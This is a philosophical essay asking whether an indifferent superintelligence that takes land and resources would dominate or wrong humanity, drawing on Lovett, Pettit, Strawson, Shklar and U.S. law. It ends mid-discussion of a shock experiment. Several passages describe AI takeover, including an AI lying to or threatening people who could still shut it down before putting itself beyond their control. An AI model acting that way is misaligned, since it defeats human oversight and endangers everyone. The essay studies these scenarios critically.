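An indifferent superintelligence could make planning very hard. Boccacci describes a woman who knows that her husband becomes violent when he drinks, so she can sleep elsewhere when he goes to the bar. Boccacci contrasts her with a worker who can't tell whether her boss will fire her. People would probably be more like the worker. They might not understand the AI's projects well enough to guess which land it would want next, and they might not survive the first time it took some to learn from it.

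The harm to autonomy might be smaller, because people would have less reason to copy or admire an AI that took no notice of their behaviour. The effect on their status as citizens is less clear. They could still vote, make laws and treat one another as equals, but none of this would protect them from the AI.

Boccacci presents this as a defence of the liberal idea of freedom, but republicans could fairly say that Boccacci concedes much of what they wanted. If living at someone's mercy makes your freedom less valuable, you have a reason to object to that person's power even if they will never use it. Kramer's villagers would then have some objection to the giant, though perhaps a weak one.

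### Friendly AI and God

Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if developers built an AI that loathed interfering and was therefore as harmless as the giant, or one that wanted to help. He considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. He objects that people need some way to check a power that stops listening to them. Their ultimate check on a government is that they can overthrow it, which they could not do to a superintelligence.

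Sparrow writes that such an AI could "eat" us if it wanted to. Even a guarantee that it would never want to does not satisfy him, though he admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He thinks people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine whose desires were limited in this way would still be an agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if it misunderstood people's interests.

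Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God doesn't exist. Nobody could overthrow this God or meet him as an equal, and his goodness wouldn't help, since Sparrow says that benevolence isn't enough. This God is unable to want anything evil, but believers don't usually conclude that he is not an agent. Luck adds that the argument would apply even to a God who never intervened in the world, as long as he could.

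Luck does not dispute that God or a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that we should want to be as free as possible. In one of Luck's examples, a friendly AI gives humanity powerful technology, and people gradually become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI can't act against human wishes, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

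Luck also points out that parents have much unchecked power over their children, and that removing all of it would do more harm than good. We should therefore want "optimal" freedom, which allows others to interfere when it is right.

A determined republican could accept the comparison and hope that there is no God. But Luck's examples show that domination might sometimes be worth accepting for the sake of something else, though not that it would be worth accepting from any AI people could build. Luck's God is good by definition, whereas developers would have to find out whether their AI was good, and Luck isn't confident that even a friendly one would be the right kind of agent.

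Sparrow's argument applies equally to an indifferent superintelligence, which would also have no reason to ask people what they wanted in the first place.

Luck's defence covers only an agent that interferes for the right reasons, so it does not apply in the same way to an indifferent AI. Such an AI would stop humanity from attacking the aliens only if the attack got in its way, and it might stop the aliens from defending themselves for the same reason.

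Luck assumes that even the God who never intervenes is good, so he would presumably step in if it were right to, unlike an indifferent AI. A closer comparison would be a God who made the universe because he liked stars, and who didn't mind what happened to the creatures that appeared on one of the planets. He might leave them alone for billions of years, but if he ever wanted their planet for another star, he would take it, as Hawking's engineer takes the valley. Someone who hopes that a good God exists has no reason to hope for this one, so Luck's comparison gives people no reason to welcome an indifferent AI.

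## Whether domination requires a relationship

Frank Lovett argues that an ex-Soviet general does not dominate the people his missiles could reach, because he has no relationship with them. This argument relies on the relationship condition, under which one party can dominate another only if they take account of each other's conduct. The argument might also apply to a superintelligence that paid no attention to what people did.

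Masters and slaves meet this condition easily. A slave watches her master's moods, and he has to think about whether she will run away or tamper with his food. A road crew and the ants in its path don't meet it, because the crew doesn't plan around what the ants will do.

Lovett set out the relationship condition in his 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*. Cotton explains in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice* that Lovett also requires that the weaker party can't easily leave and that the stronger party's power is arbitrary. Lovett calls power arbitrary when no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone constrain it.

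A superintelligence that controlled the planet would meet Lovett's other two requirements for domination, because people would have nowhere to go and nobody could enforce a rule against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett doesn't think the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves, so the AI's own goal wouldn't count as a constraint, even if it were publicly known to want only paperclips. On Lovett's account, then, whether the superintelligence dominated people would depend on whether it had a relationship with them.

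### Whether both sides must pay attention

People would certainly watch a superintelligence, even if it ignored them. So it matters whether the condition runs both ways.

Lovett describes families who share a lake. Each family can dispose of its waste properly, which takes effort, or dump it in the water, where its own contribution is barely noticeable. Each does better by dumping, whatever the others do. The families harm one another, but Lovett says they have no social relationship because no family's best choice depends on what the others choose.

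This example doesn't settle the matter, because nobody's choice at the lake depends on anybody else's. Lovett's readers describe the condition differently. Cotton first says that what is best for one party must depend on how the other behaves, then restates this as neither party having a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the other does. The two versions differ when only one party has a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the weaker side, whose likely actions must depend partly on what the stronger party does. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* reports that Lovett also says two people can't be in a relation of domination if one can act without considering the other. That makes the weaker party's attention necessary but doesn't show that it is sufficient. Lovett's definition is therefore closer to a two-way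 condition, but it can reasonably be read as one-way.

A small example shows how much it matters whether domination requires a relationship. Suppose an AI can build in a valley or elsewhere, and the people who live in the valley can stay or leave. The numbers measure how good each result is for each side.

| | People stay | People leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds in the valley | AI 10, people 0 | AI 10, people 2 |
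| AI builds elsewhere | AI 6, people 5 | AI 6, people 3 |

The AI does best by building in the valley, whatever the people do. The people's best choice depends on what the AI does, since they should leave if it builds there and stay if it doesn't. This meets the one-way condition but not the two-way condition.

Now suppose the people learn to sabotage the machines, so that building in the valley is worth only 4 to the AI if they stay. The AI should then build elsewhere if they stay and in the valley if they leave. Its best choice now depends on theirs, which meets the two-way condition. The people are also better placed than before, because there is a second stable result in which they stay and the AI builds elsewhere. Previously, the only stable result was that the AI built in the valley and they left.

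The two-way version implausibly implies that the AI can dominate these people only after they become able to resist it, and that it could stop dominating them by confiscating their tools.

Cotton makes a similar objection with the example of a factory that pollutes a neighbouring farm. The factory owner has no conscience and a formidable team of guards and lawyers, and the farmer is too poor to pay the owner to pollute less. Since nothing the farmer does will change the owner's behaviour, they have no social relationship and the owner doesn't dominate the farmer. If the farmer becomes rich enough to make a tempting offer, they have a relationship. The factory owner may then dominate the farmer, for instance if no one will buy the farm and the factory owner can hold out for a higher price out of spite.

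Lovett's defenders could reply that the pollution is a serious wrong of another kind. This is reasonable in general but awkward for Lovett, whose theory of justice aims to minimise domination. They could also say, correctly, that the farmer's money creates a new danger, because the owner can now gain by making the farmer beg. This explains why domination so often involves grovelling.

But the owner could have demanded grovelling all along by offering a day's clean water in exchange. An AI that ignored people could likewise start offering to spare their valleys if they obeyed. The stronger party can usually choose whether to deal with the weaker one. If an AI has no relationship with people only because it doesn't want one, the lack of a relationship doesn't limit its power over them. Republicans who think a master still dominates people when he chooses to be kind have little reason to think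 otherwise when he chooses to ignore them.

### Whether adjusting to power is part of domination

Alexander Bryan rejects the one-way version too. In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, he argues that people often adjust their behaviour to those who dominate them, but this is a symptom of domination, not part of what it is. Someone can manipulate your options without your knowing, and then you won't adjust to anything. If people found out about the general's missiles, they would have good reason to think about how to keep him happy. Bryan thinks they would be discovering a dependence that already existed.

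Bryan's objection seems right if the condition requires the weaker party to think about the stronger one. A slave trader could then free a village from his power by keeping his ships out of sight until the night of the raid. The condition might instead require only that the weaker party's best choice depends on the stronger one, whether or not the weaker party knows it. That avoids the objection, but then Gaus may have had a relationship with the general after all, since whether Gaus should have moved house depended on where the general might aim. The condition was attractive because it excluded that case, and this looser version no longer does.

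Bryan attributes the relationship condition to the philosopher Christopher McCammon as well as to Lovett, but when McCammon summarizes his own theory, he emphasizes the kind of power involved and how it is used. In the dissertation *Re[Public]an Reasons*, McCammon (2015) says that domination requires "impositional" power, which is enough power to make people worse off if they refuse to cooperate than if they cooperate, across a wide range of forms that cooperation might take. The holder must also use this power in "deliberative isolation", guided only by its own sense of what is best.

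An indifferent superintelligence with overwhelming power could make refusing to cooperate worse for people than almost any form of cooperation, even if it had never asked them to cooperate. It would also be about as isolated from other people's influence as an agent can be, whereas a tyrant has generals and relatives who can change his mind. So on these two tests, the AI's indifference to what people think counts in favour of calling it dominating.

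Corey Katz would drop the requirement of a relationship for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katz argues that theories built on social relationships can't explain how people living now might dominate people who haven't been born. We can ruin their climate, and they can do nothing to us. Katz would focus instead on unjust harm to people who can't resist it. The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with an imagined history in which Columbus sails around the edges of the Americas and never lands. Europeans would have had the same power to destroy the societies there, but it would be odd to call this a history of European domination.

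On Katz's view, an indifferent AI would dominate people if it unjustly harmed them, whether or not it had a relationship with them. An AI that never touched them would not dominate them, just as Columbus would not have dominated the people of the Americas if he had never landed. This fits how historians use the word "domination". But accepting it means giving up the republican claim that a kind slave-owner dominates his slave even if he never harms him.

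### Whether an AI could be anyone's superior

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In his 2023 book, *The Pecking Order*, he argues that the main complaint is about subordination, or being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit explains that Kolodny counts three ways this can happen: someone may have power over you, have more power than you over other people, or enjoy more regard than you for no good reason.

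Unequal power isn't enough by itself. Kolodny says that subordination arises only in "genuine relationships" between individual, natural persons. It also requires at least one of the following:

- The stronger person exercises the power.
- The stronger person endorses it, for example by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate them.
- The weaker person submits to it, for example by fearing its use or feeling grateful when it isn't used.

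On Kolodny's view, a superintelligence couldn't subordinate anyone because it isn't a natural person. He thinks ranking an individual below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake, and he treats artificial wills the same way. This restriction to natural persons has some basis in his suggestion that our dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. A machine would have no place in a human pecking order, even if it ran the planet's power grid.

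Suppose we drop that restriction and consider a human with the AI's power and indifference. This person wouldn't enjoy being above others or want their gifts. But people living nearby would be anxious about what the person might do next, and such anxiety is one form of submission. The genuine relationship would be missing, since it is hard to have one with somebody who never deals with you.

Pettit objects that Kolodny's account makes subordination too easy to escape. The weaker party can end it by becoming defiant or indifferent, unless the stronger party exercises or endorses its power. People living near a superintelligence might become indifferent after a few quiet years, much as people who live near a volcano stop thinking about it. They would then have no complaint of inferiority, even though the AI could still do whatever it liked with them.

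Kolodny's theory is more helpful for thinking about the people who control an AI. He says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and that citizens can complain about being inferior to those people even if they can't be inferior to the state itself. The directors of a company that controlled a superintelligence would be people with enormous power over everyone else, who might well complain of being inferior to them. If a superintelligence escaped everyone's control, nobody would have power over others through it. So on Kolodny's account, an obedient superintelligence could create masters where an uncontrolled one wouldn't. But this doesn't make the uncontrolled one acceptable, and Kolodny grants that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable too.

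### The mugger and the social structure

Gädeke's solution to the puzzle of the mugger in the park is that only some kinds of power can dominate, and an ordinary mugger doesn't have the right kind.

In a society with fair and effective laws, the mugger's power depends on luck. He can rob you because the park is empty and he happens to have a gun. If someone comes along, he may have to run, and if the police catch him, he will be punished. Gädeke calls this an opportunistic capacity to interfere. In a sexist society that tolerates or even encourages men who mug women, passers-by won't help a woman he robs, and neither will the authorities if she complains. His capacity to interfere with women is robust, because he would keep it even if the circumstances changed. He dominates the women he has noticed in the park, but not the men, since he would still be punished for robbing a man.

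Domination therefore involves more than two parties. Police and neighbours who ignore women's complaints help to sustain the mugger's power, and Gädeke calls them peripheral agents. The women are also subject to what she calls systemic domination by the norms themselves, even when there is no mugger in the park.

She has a good reason for drawing the line here. A just society can remove the laws and customs that leave one group at the mercy of another, but it can't prevent every robbery. If muggers in a just society dominated their victims, freedom from domination could mean only that interference was unlikely, and republicans would lose what distinguishes their view from Carter and Kramer's. Pettit is not persuaded and still counts power that comes from a chance opportunity as domination.

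The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports Gädeke. A man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner on the road. He can beat the old man to death if he wants to, but it would be strange to call him the master.

The escaped man's power depends on the park being empty, and calling the police could end it. A superintelligence's power over people wouldn't have these limits, and in this respect it would resemble a slave-owner's. But even an absent slave-owner needs other people to enforce his claims, and a superintelligence wouldn't. Its power would therefore be robust, as Gädeke requires, without being social in the way she has in mind.

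Gädeke sets aside the mere possibility of a deity or an alien too powerful for people to control because, she says, status is a practice between humans. Among humans, she argues, nobody gets such power unless others at least tacitly allow it, except perhaps on an island with only two inhabitants. She didn't intend her argument to show that a superintelligence couldn't dominate people, and it would be a mistake to use it that way.

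Her remarks on the state of nature suggest how the argument might extend. She thinks domination is everywhere in a society without institutions, because their absence gives power to whoever is strongest. This domination counts as social because people could change the situation by setting up effective institutions. It would stop being domination only if it became pure violence, with no relations of power left.

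An AI that depended on human institutions would fit this account fairly well. Companies would have built it, governments would have let them, and customers would have paid for its electricity. All of them would be peripheral agents who could still withdraw their support. Once the AI could run its own power stations, nobody's support would matter and no institution could restrain it. Extended in this way, Gädeke's account might imply that the AI stopped dominating people when they could no longer do anything about it. A better conclusion is that humans usually get lasting power over one another through social support, but that a machine might get it by other means.

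Some philosophers would resist this conclusion because they think a dominator must claim authority. The encyclopedia reports Rafeeq Hasan's view that even chattel slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the owners' power as legitimate. An indifferent AI wouldn't claim a right to anyone's obedience, so on this view it couldn't dominate people. This is probably the strongest reason for calling it a hazard, because claiming authority distinguishes masters from road builders. However, the view also implies that a gangster who runs a town by fear, without claiming any right to do so, doesn't dominate it, and many people would disagree.

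### Indifferent power that still needs people

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, thinks that indifferent power over people already exists. In her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she argues that companies such as Google and Facebook record what people do in order to predict and, increasingly, shape what they do next. She calls the companies' attitude "radical indifference". They measure whether people click and keep scrolling, not whether a post is true or does anyone good.

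Zuboff calls this a kind of tyranny. She also thinks the companies need the public less than older firms did, because they employ few people and most of their customers are advertisers. She compares users to the abandoned carcass of an elephant killed for its ivory, rather than to customers or a product. Yudkowsky's AI similarly has a use for people's bodies but not for the people themselves.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, makes a serious criticism of this argument in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He argues that Zuboff is too trusting of the companies' claims about how well they can influence behaviour, which they have an incentive to exaggerate when selling advertisements. In his view, their power comes mainly from monopoly. People stay on a platform they dislike because their friends are there and the company has bought or driven out its rivals.

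If Doctorow is right, the companies' power looks much like what Lovett describes, because it depends on how much people lose by leaving. Companies that may not care how their users' lives go would still hold this power. But they pay very close attention to what users do, and they would go out of business if everyone stopped using them.

The same is true of the software that manages workers in some warehouses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes algorithms that assign workloads, set standards, and cut the hours of workers who fall short, or even fire them. Workers usually have no way to contest these decisions. The software has no feelings about anyone, but it responds to how fast each person packs boxes, so workers have a reason to try to meet its standards.

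These cases show that power can dominate people while giving their welfare no weight. But the platforms need users and the warehouse needs packers, so the cases don't show that power with no use for people would dominate them.

### Being of no use to anyone

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between exploitation and nonexploitative oppression applies here. In his 1997 book, *Class Counts*, he wrote that exploitation has three parts: the exploiters' prosperity depends on the deprivation of the exploited, they shut the exploited out of important resources such as land, and they benefit by taking the fruits of the exploited people's labour. Nonexploitative oppression has the first two parts but not the third.

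Wright's main example is colonial settlement. Settlers in South Africa took land and relied on African labour. Settlers in North America mostly wanted the land and had little use for its inhabitants' labour. An exploiter needs the people it exploits, so it has to limit how badly they fare. Settlers who wanted only land would have been better off if its inhabitants had vanished, and Wright argues that genocide is always a possible strategy for oppressors of this kind.

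This dependence also gives exploited people some power. Workers can strike, and even slaves can work slowly or break tools. People who are merely in the way can fight, but they have no work to withhold. This difference closely matches the two-way relationship that Cotton finds in Lovett. A master who needs his slaves has to take account of what they do, while someone who only wants people's land may need to take account of what they do only until they stop resisting.

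Hannah Arendt made a similar point about stateless people in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Millions of Europeans lost their citizenship after the First World War, and no country wanted them. She wrote that their trouble was not that they were oppressed "but that nobody wants even to oppress them". She thought that even slaves had a place in some human community, because others needed their labour.

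Hannah Arendt suggested testing whether someone has fallen outside the law by asking whether they would benefit from committing a crime. A stateless man could be locked up or deported just for being in the country. If he stole something, he would get a trial and perhaps a lawyer, and he would be treated almost like a citizen while the case lasted, so even a legal relationship with people who wanted to punish him was better than having none.

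Arendt's example also shows that a state can dominate people it doesn't want or need. Governments that had no law for the stateless handed them over to the police, who could deal with them more or less as they pleased. A policeman who didn't care what became of a refugee could still put him over the border at night.

Some people have tried to be of no use to the powerful. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia were descended from people who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the valley kingdoms. They moved often and grew root crops, which tax collectors found hard to count and seize. If Scott is right, they gained a good deal of freedom by making themselves unprofitable to rule.

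But the hills also protected the people living there. Soldiers rarely climbed for days to collect a few sweet potatoes, so the kings had little power over the hills even when they wanted to use it. Being unprofitable to rule wouldn't give people the same protection against a superintelligence that could reach every valley with almost no effort, particularly if the land itself was worth having.

A superintelligence that had no use for people wouldn't make them work or flatter it, so they would be spared some of the worst parts of having a master. But they would lose the protection that comes from being needed, and the AI could still interfere with them whenever it chose. In most respects they would be worse off than a worker whose employer needs their labour. They might be better off than a slave in a mine, for as long as the situation lasted.

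### Before and after people can resist

An indifferent AI would probably not start out with overwhelming power. As long as people could damage its data centres or cut off its electricity, it would have to predict their actions and perhaps bargain with them, lie to them or threaten them. This would be a two-way relationship by any definition, and people would have good reason to fear the AI even though it had no interest in ruling them.

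Whether the AI dominated humans would then depend on how well their resistance worked. It couldn't interfere at will if they could reliably shut it down when it mistreated them, but it would dominate them to some degree if they could only slow it down. Gädeke's peripheral agents would also matter most here, because a company that kept the AI running despite its threats would help maintain the AI's power.

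Suppose the AI later builds its own power stations and spreads its computers so widely that nothing people do affects its plans. It stops threatening them, since it no longer needs them to do anything. On the two-way version of Lovett's condition, its domination ends. Many people might feel relieved, with some reason, because no one would be giving them orders, but they would have lost the last limit on what the AI could do to them. Pettit would say that it now dominated them more completely than before, provided it met the awareness condition by knowing what it could do to them. This seems the better description, because an occupying army keeps its power over a town when the townspeople run out of ammunition.

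Finally, imagine a few thousand survivors in a mountain valley that the AI has mapped but doesn't expect to need for another 80 years. They farm and hold elections, but they can see the construction on the plain and argue about when to move. Their best plans depend on the AI's, but not the reverse, so this case meets the one-way version of the condition.

Their great-grandchildren might not know that the AI exists, perhaps because dust hides the plain and they mistake the noise for thunder. If domination required the weaker party to take account of the stronger one, these children would not be dominated, simply because their families had forgotten to tell them about the AI. Bryan's objection is most convincing here. The children have less to worry about than their great-grandparents did, but the AI can still take the valley at any time, and it is 80 years closer to having a use for it.

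## Disregard as a wrong distinct from accident and mastery

When the AI takes the survivors' valley, they will have a new complaint: it knew they lived there, knew what its machines would do to them, and built anyway because their lives counted for nothing. If a flood had taken the valley, that would have been bad luck, and they could not have reproached the flood. The new complaint also differs from a complaint about domination, which concerns what the AI could have done to them all along and would be just as strong if the AI had never come near them.

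People often accuse one another of disregard. Suppose a landlord knows that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide but doesn't fix it because repairs cost money. He has nothing against his tenants and gains nothing if they fall ill. If the local housing law is strict, they can take him to court or move out, so he may not dominate them. But if the gas kills them, people won't call it an accident, because he knew about the leak.

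The landlord is guilty of disregard, because he knows about the danger to his tenants and doesn't care. A kind slave-owner, by contrast, dominates his slave without disregarding her. An engineer who floods an inhabited valley, and needs nobody's permission to do it, both dominates and disregards the people who live there. Disregard is therefore a fault in how an agent acts, whether or not the agent is anyone's master. The hazard argument leaves out this fault when it treats everything that isn't trying to hurt people as a natural hazard, like weather.

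### The trodden hand

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) asked whether people could go on blaming one another if every action were determined in advance. Much of his answer is about ordinary feelings such as gratitude and hurt. He points out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of malice or in "contemptuous disregard" of your existence. But you will feel a kind of resentment at the malice or disregard that you won't feel at the accident.

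Strawson groups disregard with malice. He describes resentment as a reaction to "injury or indifference", and says that we expect other people to show us some goodwill, or at least no active ill will or "indifferent disregard". A builder who doesn't know that anyone lives on her site meets this expectation even while her digger is wrecking their homes, but a builder who has seen them and keeps digging does not.

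He makes the same point about benefits. You will feel grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not if the benefit was an unintended result of a plan with some other aim. If an AI's solar collectors happened to shade the Earth just enough to stop global warming, people would be better off but would have no reason to feel grateful to the AI.

Very little contact is enough to make resentment appropriate. Strawson's examples include people who meet by chance as well as friends and colleagues, and the person who treads on your hand may be a stranger. We also feel indignation on behalf of people we have never met. So even if Lovett is right that domination requires a relationship, people could still object to disregard from an agent that had never dealt with them.

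Some pleas make resentment inappropriate without changing how we see the person in general. Strawson lists "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative", among others. The last covers someone who harms you reluctantly, for good enough reasons. An engineer might flood a village because the dam is the only way to save a city downstream. She has caused a terrible loss, but she hasn't shown that the villagers mean nothing to her. An indifferent superintelligence could not make any of these pleas. It would know what it was doing, nobody would have pushed it, and it would feel no reluctance about the harm.

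### Misfortune and injustice

In the first chapter of *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar observes that it is always easier to see misfortune than injustice in what happens to other people. She thinks most philosophers encourage this habit by treating injustice as breaking a rule, and so miss what she calls passive injustice, the failure to prevent a wrong when you could. She takes the idea from Cicero.

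In *Giving Injustice Its Due*, the lecture behind that chapter, Shklar gives the example of a supermarket cashier who short-changes a poor old man by $2.50 and brushes off his protest. The woman next to him says nothing. The manager won't help because she wants to keep her staff happy, and the small claims court doesn't hear cases worth less than $5. Shklar is hardest on the silent woman, since the others at least have some excuse.

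Rulers can be passively unjust on a larger scale. Shklar describes Giotto's Injustice, a painting in Padua that shows a ruler sitting with a pruning hook while a theft, a rape and a murder happen beneath him and two soldiers look on. She says that the worst of the completely unjust are bold enough to rob others of their dignity and lives, and that even the mildest kind of completely unjust person "simply does not care" what becomes of other people.

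This makes it harder to separate injustice from bad luck. Yack (1991), in *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*, a review of Shklar's book, gives the example of an earthquake. The earthquake is a misfortune, but its victims also suffer an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the damage. To say how much, we would need to know exactly what the officials could have done. Hannes Bajohr, Shklar's German translator, writes in De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19* that what was simply a misfortune a hundred years ago can become an injustice once an adequate response is possible.

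Yack says that only an omniscient observer could draw the line with confidence. A superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient, but it would know far better than any ministry which disasters it could prevent and what it would have to give up to prevent them. If it could deflect an asteroid by giving up a second's worth of sunlight but let the asteroid hit a city, it would seem wrong to call what happened to the people there bad luck.

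But Shklar's argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would owe humans a rescue. She says that passive injustice is a civic notion that covers only the duties of citizens and officials, and distinguishes it from a lack of charity. A superintelligence would hold no office and might belong to no political community.

The people in the valley have a simpler case, because an AI that takes their land has done something to them, whereas the woman in the supermarket only stood by. They can accept that strangers have no duty to rescue one another and still object to a stranger who builds a factory on top of them.

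Shklar's idea applies more directly to the humans around the AI. Regulators who ignored warnings about it, or engineers who noticed something wrong and kept quiet to avoid a fuss, would be passively unjust in her sense. So even if the AI itself were not blameworthy, its victims might still have suffered an injustice.

### How the law grades not caring

Criminal courts often have to decide how bad it is to kill people without wanting them dead. Many American lawyers start from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that distinguishes four grades of fault. The following table applies the definitions from UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* to a dam builder whose reservoir drowns people.

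| Grade | Attitude to the deaths | The dam builder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing them is the person's conscious object | She fills the reservoir in order to drown the villagers |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that they are practically certain | She wants the reservoir and knows the villagers can't get out |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of them | She knows some villagers may have stayed behind and doesn't check |
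| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | She never wonders whether anyone lives there, despite the smoking chimneys |

A builder who had no reason to suspect that anyone was there would fall outside all four.

The law of homicide treats the first two grades alike. H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* defines murder as killing someone purposely or knowingly. Reckless killing is usually manslaughter, but it is also murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Negligent homicide is a lesser crime. Under these rules, someone who did to a village what Hawking's engineer does to the anthill would be a murderer, even though the deaths were only a side effect of making electricity.

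Otherwise, the Code treats purpose as worse than knowledge and knowledge as worse than recklessness. *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of the book *Crime and Culpability*, questions this ranking and starts from recklessness instead. On the book's account, people are culpable when they show too little concern for the interests of others, whether they act with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An agent that gave other people zero weight would have the least concern possible without wishing them harm.

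The word "unjustifiable" matters in the definition of recklessness because almost any large project puts somebody at risk. Even a careful engineer accepts that a worker may die building her dam, but she has weighed that risk against the benefits and tried to reduce it. An indifferent engineer might build the same dam with the same number of deaths, if safety measures happened to suit her for other reasons. The workers would be no worse off under her on that project, but they would have good reason to avoid her next one, where safety measures might not suit her.

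American courts call this attitude "deliberate indifference" in prison cases. In 1989 federal officials moved Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, to a men's penitentiary in Indiana and placed her in its general population. Farmer said that another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks. She sued, alleging that the officials knew the prison was violent and that she would be especially vulnerable there. A district court ruled against her because she had never told them she was afraid.

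In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the "deliberate indifference" that violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Prison officials show it only if they know that inmates face a substantial risk of serious harm and fail to take reasonable measures against it. This is more than negligence, so an official who should have noticed the risk but didn't is not liable. But an official can be liable without wanting the harm, knowing for certain that it will happen, or knowing which inmate will attack. If the risk was obvious, a jury may infer that officials knew of it.

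The Court therefore distinguishes inattention from disregard in the same way as Pettit's awareness condition. The case also suggests why a powerful agent might owe people more than leaving them alone. Prison officials must provide food, shelter and medical care, and must protect inmates from one another. One reason is that the prison has taken away inmates' means of doing these things for themselves. An AI that controlled the planet's farmland and sunlight would have put everyone else in much the same position, whether or not it meant to. This dependence seems a better basis than citizenship for saying that such an AI would have duties to people, if it could have duties at all.

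Wildlife law is an even closer parallel to the anthill. In the United States, the Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes harming or killing it. Eubanks explains in *Subverting Congress' Intent* that the ban covers both deliberate and incidental harm, but that the government can issue permits for incidental harm, which results from an otherwise lawful activity, such as building a dam, but is not its purpose. NOAA Fisheries, in *What does take mean under the Endangered Species Act*, calls such harm "unintentional, but not unexpected", which describes disregard well, or at least its effects.

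Under section 10 of the U.S. *Endangered Species Act*, a builder who wants a permit must submit a plan that states the likely effects on the species, how she will reduce them, and which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them. She has to think about the animals, but she may still kill some of them, as long as this doesn't appreciably reduce the species' chances of surviving and recovering in the wild.

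If an AI applied that standard to humans, it could kill nearly everyone, leave a thriving reserve of 50,000 people in New Zealand, and truthfully report that the species was recovering. The law allows this standard for owls because it protects species more than individual animals. People would need the AI to owe a duty to each of them.

Habitat protection has recently weakened. For decades, federal rules defined "harm" to include "significant habitat modification or degradation", a definition that the Supreme Court upheld, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026). The Trump administration withdrew the definition in July 2026. According to SEJ's *Trump Allows Habitat Destruction in Endangered Species Rollback* (2026), destroying a nest or habitat is now illegal only if it is intentional. *ESA Harm Rule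 Reshapes Wildlife Protection* (Jones, 2026) describes the change more narrowly, saying that changing a habitat no longer automatically counts as take unless the facts show direct injury or death, and that federal agencies must still avoid endangering listed species.

An indifferent AI would probably kill most people by damaging their habitat, so a rule that counted only direct injuries would miss most of those deaths.

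### Whether it makes sense to blame an AI

Strawson describes another set of pleas, which apply to the person instead of the act. If someone is a small child, or severe mental illness has cut him off from reality, we tend to stop resenting him altogether. We adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or avoid him. We can fight him and even negotiate with him, but we can't reason with him.

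This is roughly how people would have to deal with an indifferent superintelligence. They could bargain while they still had something it wanted. But if they told it that drowning them was wrong, it would take this only as a report that humans object to drowning, which it would already know.

But most of Strawson's reasons for the objective attitude don't apply to a superintelligence. He mentions people whose picture of reality is pure fantasy, and people acting out purposes they aren't conscious of. A superintelligence would understand reality better than anyone and do exactly what it meant to do. Of the people he describes, it most resembles the "moral idiot". So the question is whether an inability to respond to moral reasons is enough by itself to exempt an otherwise brilliant agent from blame.

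One reason to think so is that resentment involves a demand, and it seems pointless to demand something from an agent that can't provide it. Nobody resents Stockfish for taking their queen. McGeer (2014) also reads Strawson as a consequentialist about responsibility, meaning that his defence of blame depends partly on what the practice achieves. If that is right, there is less to be said for blaming a machine that blame can't influence. (It might still influence other people who were thinking of building one.)

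On the other hand, we do resent some people whom no argument would move. A contract killer who has never felt guilt seems no less to blame than one who hesitates. His victims' families object that he understood what he was doing and did it anyway, and a superintelligence would understand its own actions even better.

But we may blame the killer because we suspect he could have become a different sort of man. If an AI's training had left it with goals that no moral reason could ever change, it would be more like Stockfish. If it could revise its goals for good reasons but ignored the reasons people gave it, it would be more like the killer. Nobody can say in advance which would be true of a superintelligence. Even if we knew that it gave people zero weight, we would not know what could have changed its goals.

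The more firmly an AI's goals are fixed, the weaker the case for blaming it for disregard, because it could not have cared, but fixed goals don't weaken the charge of domination, since a slave-owner whose character can't change is still a master. Someone who wants an objection to a superintelligence that doesn't depend on its moral capacities should therefore prefer the republican complaint about domination. If the AI can't be blamed, critics can still direct the complaint of disregard at its makers, who can respond to moral reasons.

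### Being shocked, betrayed and ignored

Several experiments have tested how people react to harms with different causes. The harms are small, for obvious reasons.

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave electric shocks to 48 people, each of whom had a partner who seemed to choose between a shock and a harmless task involving sounds. Some participants received a shock when their partner had chosen it. Others received the same shock when their partner had chosen the sounds without knowing that a shock would follow. The intended shocks hurt more, averaging about 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the unintended ones. People also got used to the unintended shocks but not to the intended ones.

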